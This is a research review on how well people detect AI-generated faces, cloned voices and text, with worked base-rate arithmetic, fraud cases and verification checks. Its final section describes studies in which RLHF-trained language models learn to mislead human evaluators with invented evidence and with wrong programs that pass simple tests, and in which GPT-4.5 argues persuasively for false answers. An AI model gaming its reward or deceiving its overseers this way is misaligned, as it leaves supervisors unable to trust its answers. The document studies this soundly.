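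Kamali and colleagues report unusually large gains from training, of 9 points overall and 14.2 on real images, but these figures do not measure the training's effect. One group of analysts judged image set A before the course and set B after it, and gained about 1 point. The other group judged the sets in the opposite order and gained about 10. The reported 9 points is the difference between those two gains. Since both groups took the course, the difference mainly shows that set A was easier. The same calculation gives a gain of 39.8 points on portraits, which would have raised the analysts' accuracy from 69.3% to over 100%.

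The two groups' gains average about 5.5 points, with roughly 8 points on AI images and 3 on real ones. The 3-point gain could easily be due to chance, but the analysts caught more fakes without flagging more real photographs as fake. The difference between the sets does not affect the 0.36 rise in their d'. There was no untrained group to measure the effect of practice, but it was probably small, because the analysts got no feedback on their answers and Rehman's coffee group barely improved.

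The analysts may have avoided extra false alarms partly because their course included a few real photographs with flaws, such as blurring from compression, which taught them that a flaw doesn't prove an image is AI-generated. They also had unlimited time and could zoom in, and they spent an average of 27 seconds on each image. Their written comments became more specific after the course. Before it, they wrote comments like "something looks off", and afterwards one explained that "chair seats don't levitate, usually".

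Other training on how to spot artefacts has had mixed results. Nightingale and Farid's training, with feedback after every answer, raised accuracy on StyleGAN2 faces from 48% to 59%. Gray and colleagues describe an experiment by Bray and others in which written advice about flaws made no significant difference, even when reminders appeared throughout the test. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and others in which training raised accuracy on GAN portraits by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5.

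All such courses work only if the fakes have flaws. Gray and colleagues cite research on morphs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use the same passport. Training helped people detect morphs with blurred hair and jawlines. It didn't help when other researchers removed those flaws and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as smooth skin. A fraudster who needs only one profile picture can discard faces with obvious flaws, such as strange teeth.

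### What super-recognisers notice

A course on spotting flaws such as strange teeth and hairlines helped super-recognisers at least as much as it helped typical observers. Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognisers had been relying on different cues, since the course should have helped them less if they had already been spotting these flaws.

Dunn, White and colleagues, in *Too good to be true*, removed faces with obvious flaws and tested 36 super-recognisers, who were right about 57% of the time. That was 7 points better than 89 motivated volunteers and 15 points better than a typical sample, which implies that the typical sample scored well below 50%, as Miller and colleagues' participants did. The super-recognisers were more likely to call a face AI-generated the closer it was to the average face, as measured by face-recognition software, so they probably use averageness as a cue.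 The motivated volunteers showed no such pattern.

Super-recognisers apparently treat average-looking faces as a sign of AI, unlike the ordinary viewers studied by Miller and colleagues, though not very successfully. The difference in scores implies that a randomly chosen super-recogniser would outscore a motivated volunteer about 65% of the time. Hiring people based on a face-recognition test would therefore improve detection only modestly.

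The talent may not extend far beyond still faces. Gray and colleagues cite a study in which super-recognisers were no better than other people at detecting deepfake videos. Even with still faces, Sulimani and colleagues found little connection between how well participants remembered faces and how well they told real ones from fakes. But they tested only 54 people, few of whom are likely to have been super-recognisers, and could have missed a modest connection.

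Gilbert (February 2026) concluded in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, a university news article about Dunn's study, that the skill probably could not be easily taught, because super-recognisers had only limited success. Four months later, a team that included Dunn published evidence that it could.

### Teaching people to use overall impressions

The new study, by Dawel and colleagues, trained 45 people using about 100 faces, each labelled as human or AI-generated (by StyleGAN3). Trainees rated the faces on six qualities and had to work out for themselves how the two kinds differed on them: the AI faces tended to be more symmetrical, well proportioned and attractive, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive.

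*People can learn to spot AI faces*, by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, describes one of the tests, in which participants had to pick out the AI-generated face from three new faces, two of them human. Guessing would give 33%, and participants were right 40% of the time before training and 80% afterwards. Everyone improved, and several people scored close to 100%.

Suspicion can't explain this gain, because everyone had to choose exactly one face. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, 40% on this test corresponds to a d' of about 0.2 and 80% to about 1.65. Someone with a d' of 1.65 and no bias would also be right about 80% of the time when judging single faces. The increase in d' is about twice what Gray's super-recognisers gained from learning about flaws and more than three times what typical observers gained.

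Participants were also more confident about the answers they got right than about the ones they got wrong, but only after training. This matters because people who know when they are unsure can ask for other evidence.

Dawel's team checked that people didn't improve just by taking the test twice. The Canadian replication at the University of Victoria got equally strong results, and the training worked as well online as in person. In *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, MacLaurin quotes James Tanaka, head of the Canadian group, as saying that accuracy rose by "nearly 30 per cent" in less than an hour. That is well short of doubling, so he may have meant percentage points or a different test.

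### Why impressions might work better

According to Dawel and her co-authors, people can judge the six qualities accurately but often draw the wrong conclusion from them. They may assume that a face that looks a bit odd is artificial, when unusual features are more common in real faces. Labelled examples show them whether each quality suggests a real or an artificial face. Trainees don't have to learn to see anything new, and they can judge these qualities in every face, whereas looking for a misplaced tooth helps only with the few fakes that have one.

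Correcting the misreading probably explains only part of the trainees' success. If Gray's untrained typical observers, whose d' was −0.49, had reversed all their answers, their d' would have been 0.49 and they could have been right about 60% of the time. Dawel's trainees did much better than that, so they must also have learned to rely more on helpful impressions that they had previously ignored or used inconsistently.

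They also scored slightly better than guessing before the training, which is odd if people generally interpret the cues the wrong way round. The test format may have helped them, because anyone who noticed that one of the three faces differed from the other two could pick it without knowing what AI faces look like. Or they may have used some cues correctly and others incorrectly, as Miller and colleagues' participants did.

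Gray's trainees spent five minutes learning about artefacts from a handful of faces, while Dawel's spent up to an hour rating their impressions of about 100, so it is too early to conclude that teaching impressions works better. An hour of studying artefacts might help more than five minutes does. People might also learn as much from seeing 100 labelled faces without rating them, since the check on retaking the test doesn't show which part of the training mattered. Bray's experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because only showing people labelled fakes did not significantly improve their accuracy. A fair comparison would train one group on artefacts and another on impressions, using the same faces and the same amount of time.

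### Other generators and careful forgers

Dawel's team acknowledges that the clues its trainees learned from StyleGAN3 faces may not work on faces made by other programs. Distinctiveness would have misled the trainees about the diffusion faces used by Ivory and colleagues, and memorability would have misled them about the AI faces in Sulimani's experiment.

The team hopes to deal with new programs by updating the training faces, but has not shown that this works. Updating a course on artefacts is also unproven, though an outdated one may do less harm. Someone who looks for a misplaced tooth and finds none is no worse off than before the course, but someone who has learned that average faces are fake will get faces wrong if the generator produces unusual ones.

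Dawel and her co-authors also don't know how long the benefit lasts or whether it extends to older adults and children. The Southampton programme's 20-day result is encouraging, but it comes from a different course.

Even with StyleGAN3, a forger can choose which face to use. The estimated d' of 1.65 means that, to a trained viewer, the average fake looks 1.65 standard deviations more artificial than the average real face. If a forger generates ten faces, the best one will typically look about 1.5 standard deviations more natural than the average fake, and almost as natural as the average real face. He could remove most of the trained viewer's advantage by spending a minute choosing. This assumes that he sees the faces exactly as she does. He could take the same course to bring his judgments closer to hers, but some of the variation comes from her own inconsistency, so choosing would help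 him less in practice.

Training will also change which real people viewers mistake for AI. Trained viewers are likely to suspect someone with a regular, attractive face who shows little emotion, which describes many professional headshots.

### Pooling several people's answers

A majority vote among several people is more accurate than one person's judgement only when individuals are right more often than not. If nine people judge a face independently and each has a 57% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 67% of the time. If each has only a 43% chance, as with AI-generated faces that look more real than real ones, the figure falls to about 33%.

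A group's majority vote can be less accurate than its average member, even when that member is right more than half the time. If 80% of people are right about each face in one half of a test, but only 34% are right about each face in the other half, the average person scores 57%. The majority vote of a very large group would be right on nearly all of the first half and wrong on nearly all of the second, scoring about 50%.

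Dunn and colleagues found that pooling answers made super-recognisers more accurate but did not help typical observers. However, Gray and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and Cartledge in which crowds did improve detection, so pooling may sometimes help ordinary people. Whether it does probably depends on how many of the faces mislead most viewers. Gray and colleagues suggest pooling the answers of trained super-recognisers. If each had a 64% chance of being right about any given face, and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority of nine would be right about 81% of the time. Real groups would probably do less well, because the same faces tend to fool everyone.

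Asking a crowd for their impressions of a face may work better than asking whether it is real. Miller and colleagues' program classified 94% of faces correctly using only people's average impressions. The program interpreted those impressions correctly, whereas a majority vote gives the wrong answer when most voters misinterpret them. But it needed hundreds of raters for each face and labelled examples from the same generator, which makes it impractical for checking a single profile picture.

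### Frequent users of language models

Experience seems to help much more with written articles. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to read 300 non-fiction articles and decide whether a human or an AI had written each one. The majority verdict of five readers who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. These readers had received no training or feedback, and they succeeded even when the researchers had altered the AI text to disguise it. They noticed words that language models overuse, but also considered how formal, original and clear the writing was.

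In Jones and Bergen's chats, by contrast, frequent chatbot users had no consistent advantage. Judges saw only a few short messages, far less text than an article, and the most successful models were prompted to play a character. Each judge also decided alone, whereas Russell's readers benefited from pooling their judgments.

The AI articles came from 2024 and early 2025 versions of GPT-4o, Claude and o1. Newer models may have lost some of the habits that gave those articles away, so readers who still look for the words older models often used would miss more AI articles. But frequent users may also have learned the newer models' habits through daily use. The 2025 experiment therefore doesn't show how well such readers would detect articles from 2026 models. To test this, researchers would have to give frequent users new articles from current models, along with human articles on the same subjects.

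## What an unreliable judge is worth as a safeguard

Someone who can partly tell cloned voices from real ones may still be almost useless at screening phone calls, because nearly all calls are genuine. Her judgement is more useful when fraud is already likely, but a lot also depends on what she does once she suspects it.

### One correct alarm in 500

Müller and Choong's players caught 71.2% of the fake voices and wrongly flagged 35.9% of the real ones. Suppose people answering the phone did equally well, and 100 in every 100,000 calls were fake (a figure chosen only for illustration). They would catch about 71 of the fakes, but they would also flag about 35,900 of the 99,900 genuine callers. Only about one in 500 flagged calls would be fake.

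Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, give the general rule. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of calls that are fake, then:

chance that an alarm is right = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

The same rule is simpler in odds. The likelihood ratio is 0.712 / 0.359, or about 2, so an alarm roughly doubles the odds that the caller is fake. Odds of 1 to 999 become about 2 to 999. When the listener decides that a voice is real, the original odds fall by a little more than half. The table applies these two ratios to different shares of fakes.

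| Calls that are fake | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance that a caller judged real is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 18% | 5% |
| 50% | 66% | 31% |
| 80% | 89% | 64% |

Most experiments use roughly equal numbers of fake and real items, which makes their volunteers' suspicions look fairly trustworthy. Some real settings may have a similar mix. Farid estimates that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). If he is right, someone as accurate as Müller and Choong's players would be right about two-thirds of the posts they called fake.

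A call is more likely to be fake if it includes a suspicious request. Few phone calls are fake, but a much larger share of those demanding a secret transfer to a foreign account must be. If the request alone makes fraud 80% likely, a voice that sounds real lowers that only to 64%, and paying would still be reckless.

If one call in 1,000 is fake, listeners who catch the same 71% of fakes would have to flag only about one genuine caller in 1,400 for half of their alarms to be right. That requires a sensitivity (d') of about 3.7, and the players' was 0.92. The officers in TSA's SPOT programme had an even harder task, because far fewer than one airline passenger in 1,000 is a terrorist.

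Whether such weak evidence is worth acting on depends on the action. Suppose that hanging up and calling back costs the equivalent of $1 in time and trouble, and always exposes an impostor. Calling back is then worthwhile if:

chance of a fake × money at risk > cost of checking

With $5,400 at stake, the amount Deborah Del Mastro lost, any chance of a fake above 1 in 5,400 justifies calling back. In the top row of the table, the chance is about 1 in 2,200 even after the listener judges the voice real, so she should call back however the caller sounds. Refusing to help is a much more serious step. If turning away a son who really has had an accident is as bad as paying a fraudster, she should refuse only when a fake is more likely than not. A suspicious voice raises the chance that high only if it was already above about one in three.

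### From the laboratory to the phone

Müller and Choong's players knew they were there to spot fakes, but nobody prompts a fraudster's victim to ask whether the caller is real. When Groh and colleagues didn't mention fakes, participants raised a suspicion about 13% of the fake audio clips and 9% of the real ones. At those rates, people answering the 100,000 calls would catch only 13 of the 100 fakes. They would wrongly suspect far fewer genuine callers, about 9,000, but only about one suspicion in 700 would be correct.

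Lewis and colleagues tested whether a warning helps people spot a deepfake, showing clips of the actor Tom Cruise to 1,093 people in Britain. One group watched five real clips, and another watched four real clips and a high-quality deepfake. Without a warning, 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said they noticed something out of the ordinary, so the deepfake made no detectable difference. The researchers told a third group beforehand that at least one of the five clips was fake. Only 21.6% of that group picked the deepfake and nothing else, and nearly half picked more than one clip.

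The 21.6% counts only people who were right about all five clips, so it understates how accurate viewers were on individual clips. Someone who is right about 74% of individual clips will get five in a row right about 22% of the time, if their mistakes are unrelated. The warned viewers may therefore have been about as accurate as most volunteers in experiments of this kind. In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), unwarned viewers were right 51% of the time, 15 points below warned viewers in earlier work, although some of that gap could come from differences between the two studies.

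Victims also have little time, but hurrying may not make them much worse at noticing fakes. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) gave some participants extra time to think before judging pairs of videos and found no significant benefit. Haste probably does more harm by stopping people from checking. Strong emotion could also matter. In a later experiment by the same team, participants who had been made angry wrongly flagged about five percentage points more of the real videos, with no significant change on the fakes. Anger is a poor substitute for the fear of a parent who hears her daughter crying, but researchers could hardly recreate that fear.

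Fraudsters can choose which fake to use and whom to try it on. They can discard poor clones and use commercial services, whose voices Müller and Choong's players detected only 61.3% of the time. If a fraudster calls five employees of a company and each has a 61.3% chance of noticing, the chance of fooling at least one is about 91%, assuming each judges independently. The company is safer if the first person to notice warns the others.

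Knowing the person being impersonated could help or hurt. It gives the victim something to compare the voice with, but a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion told Arshad that a familiar voice lowers our defences. In Lewis and colleagues' experiment, people more familiar with Tom Cruise's work were no better at picking out the deepfake. Unlike film fans, though, friends and relatives can ask about things an outsider wouldn't know.

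The victim's main advantage is the content of the call. Volunteers in a listening test hear a harmless sentence and can judge only the voice, whereas a victim hears a request and can consider whether it makes sense. The laboratory figures therefore understate people's chances of stopping a fraud, even if they overstate how well people can detect a fake voice. None of these experiments measured the net effect, and a well-prepared fraudster will try to make the request plausible.

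### Two frauds that used familiar voices

The Hong Kong finance worker whose doubts faded during a video call worked for Arup, a London-based design firm with more than 18,000 employees (Fortune, 2024). Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that the fraudsters created the fakes from YouTube video and audio of his colleagues.

Conversation should make impostors easier to catch, but this call involved very little. According to SC Media, the worker introduced himself when asked and didn't otherwise speak directly with anyone. The fake executives gave him instructions and the call ended abruptly. The fraudsters may therefore have needed only prepared clips, and he had no chance to test them with a question. He then made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, about $25.6 million. According to Dezeen, the fraud came to light when he raised the matter with head office. If he had done that before the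 first transfer, the fraudsters would probably have got nothing.

In February 2026 fraudsters took €95 million from Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, according to two people familiar with the case cited in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). The bank declined to comment. Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a foreign deal. A caller who seemed to be a senior partner at a well-known law firm then confirmed the request. The chairman knew the lawyer and recognised his voice, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), which retells a Corriere della Sera investigation. Emails that appeared to come from the law firm supplied the account details, but the real lawyer knew nothing about the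 scheme.

The bank's internal controls flagged irregularities in the transfers. A Chinese bank then blocked more than €40 million and sent it back, and Italian and Portuguese prosecutors traced another €13 million to a bank in Portugal. The fraudsters converted about €36 million into cryptocurrency, and it is still missing. The published figures leave about €6 million unexplained. The controls saved more than half the money without anyone having to judge a voice, and they would have saved all of it if they had worked before the bank sent the transfers.

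The chairman probably felt that he had already checked, since a message, a phone call and several emails all agreed. But the fraudsters had started all of those conversations, so the agreement showed only that they had prepared well. The finance director had to arrange the transfers, but he acted on the chairman's instructions and so relied on the same fake call without having heard it.

These cases can't show how often people catch voice clones by ear, because newspapers report frauds that cost a company millions but seldom report calls that an employee found odd and hung up on.

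### Checks that do not depend on the voice

Several kinds of check give the same answer however good the imitation is. Each has its own weak point.

| Check | What an impostor has to do to pass | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a known number | Take over the real person's phone | The person doesn't answer, or the caller won't let the victim hang up |
| Code word | Learn or guess the word | The family never agreed on one, or a frightened relative forgets it |
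| Second approval | Deceive two people separately | The second person relies on the first |
| Signed provenance | Steal a signing key, or get a fake signed | Most genuine recordings have no signature |
| Disclosure label | Leave the label off | Fraudsters ignore the law |

Calling back works only if the victim already has the real person's number. The attorney who got a call in Farid's voice also saw Farid's number, because caller ID can be faked. Intercepting a call that the victim makes herself is much harder. Deborah Del Mastro's caller made calling back difficult by keeping her on the line, but someone else with another phone can try to reach the relative in the meantime.

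A code word can be far stronger evidence than a voice. If a real relative remembers it nine times in ten and an impostor guesses it one time in 1,000, hearing the right word multiplies the odds that the caller is genuine by 900. Deciding that the voice sounds real multiplies them by only about 2.2. If the request has made fraud 80% likely, the right word cuts that chance to about 0.4%. Failing to produce the word is weaker evidence, since one real relative in ten would also forget it. It multiplies the odds of a fake by about ten, which is a good reason to call back but not to abandon someone who may be in trouble.

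U.S. Bank recommends that companies not allow any one person to request, approve and carry out a payment. It also advises staff to verify urgent requests by calling an executive's official number or using company email. The two measures work best together. Fideuram's finance director could have checked independently by contacting Intesa's chief executive himself before sending the money.

### What happens when software gives its opinion

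Fear doesn't affect detection software, which can be much more accurate than people on the kinds of fakes it was trained on. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time. If it were equally accurate on fakes and real voices, its likelihood ratio would be about 17. With one fake in every 1,000 calls, about one alarm in 59 would then be right. That is more than eight times the players' rate, but the detector would still raise about 5,500 false alarms per 100,000 calls.

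Speech deepfake detectors can become much less accurate on unfamiliar recordings. In *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) measured how often a randomly chosen fake was rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip, so 50% is chance. Detectors scored 100% on clips like those they had trained on but about 25% on clips from other sources, partly because they often labelled real speech as fake. People scored about 74% without having seen any examples beforehand. Someone using the software on a new kind of recording would have no way of knowing that it had failed.

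The study by Groh, Epstein and colleagues is the most informative about combining people with software. It used the program that won a contest with 2,116 teams and a million dollars in prizes. The program correctly classified 65% of 4,000 videos that were new to it. The researchers drew 50 videos at random from that set, half of them fake, and 304 recruited participants judged 20 each. After each answer, participants saw the program's estimate of how likely the video was to be fake and could change their answer.

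Participants' accuracy rose from 66% to 73% when they could revise their answers after seeing the program's. The program happened to do better on these 50 videos than on the full set, getting 80% right, so the average participant would have done better still by copying it. People adjusted their answers in only 24% of cases. But when the researchers averaged many people's revised answers, the result was more accurate than either the program's answers or the crowd's original average.

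The program's mistakes also influenced people. On the 40 videos it classified correctly, participants' answers became 10.4% more accurate on average. On the other ten, where it was wrong or undecided, they became 2.7% less accurate. The damage was much greater with two fake videos of political leaders, to which the program gave very low chances of being fake:

| Fake video | Program's estimate that it was fake | Participants right before seeing it | Participants right afterwards |
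|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un | 2% | 56% | 34% |
| Vladimir Putin | 8% | 70% | 55% |

At least two in five of the people who had been right about the Kim video abandoned the correct answer. The researchers suggest that the program failed because it had learned from face swaps, while these videos altered lip movements. Participants could also consider whether Kim or Putin would speak English or say such a thing, which the program could not do, so some gave up sensible doubts because of a number that didn't take them into account.

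Müller and Choong propose sending recordings to a person when the software is unsure. That would help with borderline cases, but neither leader's video would have reached a person, because the software gave confident estimates of 2% and 8%. It might be better to have people record their own judgement and reasons first, then check the source if there is any serious disagreement, though nobody in the experiment could do that check. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) still describes both people and detectors as unreliable on their own, and cites this work as evidence that crowds with access to software can do better.

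The contest program dates from 2020, and both detectors and fakes have improved since then. Even recent software can do very well on still faces but fail on video, as it did in *Is this real?*.

### Signatures and labels

Another approach is to identify genuine recordings instead of fakes. With signed provenance, a camera or editing program attaches a cryptographic signature to a file, along with a record of where it came from and how it has changed. Anyone can then check whether the file has been altered since it was signed. The signature shows which device or organisation signed the file, but not that what it depicts is true. A missing signature is weak evidence that a file is fake while most genuine files are unsigned. Groh, Epstein and colleagues also note that the most worrying deepfakes typically appear on social media without the background data that forensic examiners use.

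Laws can also require the makers of synthetic content to label it. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems that interact with people, programs that generate content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and the publication of deepfakes and of AI-generated text on matters of public interest (Greenberg Traurig, *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*). These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Generators must mark their output in a machine-readable form, but those already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply (European Commission, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Mondaq, 2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published in July, offer non-binding advice on applying the rules.

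Such rules could make honest uses of AI easier to recognise. They do less against criminals, who can use a program that doesn't mark its output or try to remove the marks. A mark may still help when a fraudster uses an ordinary commercial service, as the maker of the fake Biden call did. But the person answering a call can't hear a machine-readable mark, so her phone company or an app would have to detect it during the call and warn her. The rules may also lead people to treat unlabelled content as genuine.

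### Suspicion as a reason to check

INTERPOL has warned that people can't rely on a voice to identify a caller, according to CaraComp's *Deepfake voice scam news today* (2026). CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software, advises people to treat any urgent request for money or codes as unverified, hang up, and contact the person through a number or channel they already know. Avatier's *Deepfake voice* reports that in May 2025 the FBI warned of AI-generated voice messages that claimed to come from senior US officials. Avatier, which sells security software, gives much the same advice as CaraComp.

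The wording of such advice matters. Lewis and colleagues cite an experiment in which a general warning about deepfakes made people disbelieve the videos that followed, whether or not they were fake. Telling people to distrust voices could likewise make them disbelieve genuine callers, but they can follow advice to call back before sending money without distrusting anybody.

The earlier example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 callers ask for money or a password, including all 100 impostors, and that calling back always exposes an impostor.

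| When the person calls back | Genuine callers checked | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| The voice sounds fake | 35,900 | 71 |
| The caller wants money and the voice sounds fake | 323 | 71 |
| The caller wants money and the voice arouses suspicion without any prompting | 81 | 13 |
| The caller wants money | 900 | 100 |

The first two rows assume that people listen as carefully as Müller and Choong's players, and the third uses the unprompted rates of Groh and colleagues' participants. Calling back about every request for money catches 29 more fakes than calling back only when the voice also sounds wrong. It also requires 577 more calls to genuine people, or about 20 for each additional fraud prevented. Those calls are worth making if each fraud would have cost thousands of dollars, but they might not be for a parent whose teenager asks for bus fare twice a week. A family or company can set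 an amount below which nobody has to check.

People still have good reason to listen to their suspicions, because a rule about money covers only the requests that someone thought to include. The people impersonating US officials first built a rapport with their targets and only then sought access to their accounts. A target who followed the rule would have had no reason to check during those early messages, but might have noticed something strange about them. Suspicion can also combine many small oddities that nobody could list in advance, such as an unusual hour, an unfamiliar phrase and a slightly flat voice. It will often be wrong, but a false alarm does little harm if the person calls back to check and doesn't accuse anyone or refuse to help.

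The same reasoning doesn't justify skipping a check because a face or voice seems right. A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary phone call, but someone who is falsely reassured can lose everything the caller asks for. If Arup had required its finance worker to confirm the payment with head office, it wouldn't have mattered how convincing the faces on his screen were.

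## Whether people can catch an AI system's own false statements

In the frauds described so far, a person told the lie and software supplied the voice or the face. An AI system can also make false statements of its own, which the people who use or supervise it have to notice. They are poor at noticing them when they have only the answer and its tone to judge by, and better when they can check the answer against something else.

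### Why a machine's manner reveals little

Leakage theories apply to human liars because the same body feels the fear or guilt and produces the speech. A language model has no such body, and its tone comes from training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of answers shape what the model produces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this training as largely changing a model's style, for example by making its answers warmer and more supportive. A model can write in that style whether or not its answer is true.

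Many false statements aren't lies. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) calls a model's output deceptive only if it contradicts information available to the model and if believing it would help the model carry out its instructions. This definition doesn't require the model to have feelings. A model that gives a wrong date because it never learned the right one isn't lying, so even a perfect lie detector would miss the error.

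False answers could still differ visibly from true ones, because an instruction to deceive may change how a model writes. But there is no reason to expect every model to change in the same way. For example, one might hedge when its answers are false, while another might sound more confident.

### Training on human approval

RLHF rewards answers that people approve of, including wrong ones that look right. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a 2017 case in which a human evaluator gave a robot hand positive feedback because they thought it had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball.

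*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether something similar happens with written answers. In a reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, another small model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The students could run the program.

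The researchers then trained each model with RLHF, using automatic stand-ins for human approval as the reward. One reading model learned from a program that imitated ratings of similar arguments, and another from a program that imitated the public's general preferences among chatbot answers. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled how the students checked programs. In this table, a hit is a wrong answer that the evaluator correctly called wrong.

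| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers caught, before → after RLHF | Evaluators' overall error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 59.0% → 34.9% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 53.3% → 29.8% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 70.4% → 52.1% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks themselves. In the version with general preferences, about half the answers were right, so evaluators who had only become more trusting would have offset many of their extra mistakes on wrong answers by accepting more right ones. But the evaluators' overall error rate rose, so they also got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the other reading model, they did worse than chance.

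After RLHF, the reading models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, but wrong ones could still pass every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the results.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found serious problems in the training code. It had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The program that supplied the reward was not given the passage, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. When they gave the full text to both the model being trained and the reward program, and switched to a newer model, training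 raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, whereas in the original setup it had fallen as the reward rose. They reran only the version with general preferences and did not repeat the human study.

In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen's team said they had deliberately withheld the passage from one of the reward programs because real reviewers often lack the time to check a long document. That is true of many reviewers, but it does little to justify keeping most of the passage from the model being trained. The human results still show that people accept more falsehoods from a model that has learned to persuade without learning to be right, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models. The programming result has a similar but smaller problem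 because the code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions.

### What makes an answer convincing

According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people tend to trust answers with references more, even when the references are irrelevant or made up, but trust the answers less once they check the references. Fluent writing and a confident tone also lead people to overestimate an answer's reliability. A question's difficulty seems to have little effect on trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers to unusually worded questions almost as much as answers to ordinary ones (a correlation of −0.06), although models may be less accurate on the unusual ones.

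People sometimes trust an AI's wrong answers more than its right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw answers without sources or explanations agreed with 78.2% of the wrong ones and 67.2% of the right ones, a d' of −0.33. They were also quicker and more confident when the answer was wrong. This result depends on the questions, which the researchers chose because most people in a pilot study got them wrong. The false answers probably matched what many participants already believed.

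In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates answers to university entrance problems in maths, physics and chemistry that they would struggle to solve themselves. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Five groups of 25 saw different explanations. Rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit, and rejecting a right one counts as a false alarm.

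| What participants saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.16 |
| Answer with an argument for it | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 |
| Answer with a summary of the model's reasoning | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 |
| Answer with the model's full written reasoning | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 |
| Answer with arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 |

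The full reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as the arguments for and against did, judging by d' figures calculated from Palod and colleagues' percentages. It also made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against really helped, which the d' figures don't support. No group did well. Each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements, so even the largest difference in wrong answers rejected, 11 points, could be due to chance. The arguments for and against may still be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer would be harmful.

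Warnings can lower trust in language models without showing people which answers to doubt. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health information, people who read about the risks trusted the models less than those who didn't (2.73 versus 3.13 on a five-point scale), but their confidence in deciding when to rely on a model did not change significantly. The study measured attitudes, so it doesn't show whether they would have rejected more false answers.

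### Telling a machine's lies from its true statements

Researchers have also told models to mislead people. MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which nearly 600 people judged true and false news headlines with feedback from an AI system. The system's deceptive explanations could be more persuasive than its accurate ones.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues, who also ran the three-party Turing tests, gave people more chance to question the AI. In their experiments, students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, whether true or false. The students knew only that their advisor might sometimes be wrong.

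Students had some success when they knew the subject. In the first conversation, about a question they had answered confidently, they rejected 43% of the advisor's false answers and 16% of its true ones when it disagreed with them, a d' of about 0.8. In the last conversation of the first experiment, about a question they felt unsure of, they rejected 18% of false answers and 24% of true ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students probably relied on what they already knew, because if the model's manner had revealed which answers were false, they should have noticed in both conversations.

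A third experiment, with 420 students, tested whether they would learn to distrust a bad advisor. The advisor was right in all of the first four rounds or wrong in all of them. In the fifth it always argued for a false answer, against a correct one that the students had given with 95% confidence on average. This is how often students in the conversation groups gave in:

| Advisor's first four answers | Students learned the right answer each time | Students got no feedback |
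|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

When students got no feedback, four false answers in a row did not make an advisor significantly less persuasive. With feedback, students became wary of the bad advisor, but two-thirds gave up a correct answer when an advisor with a previously perfect record misled them. A supervisor who checks a few easy answers and then trusts the rest could make the same mistake.

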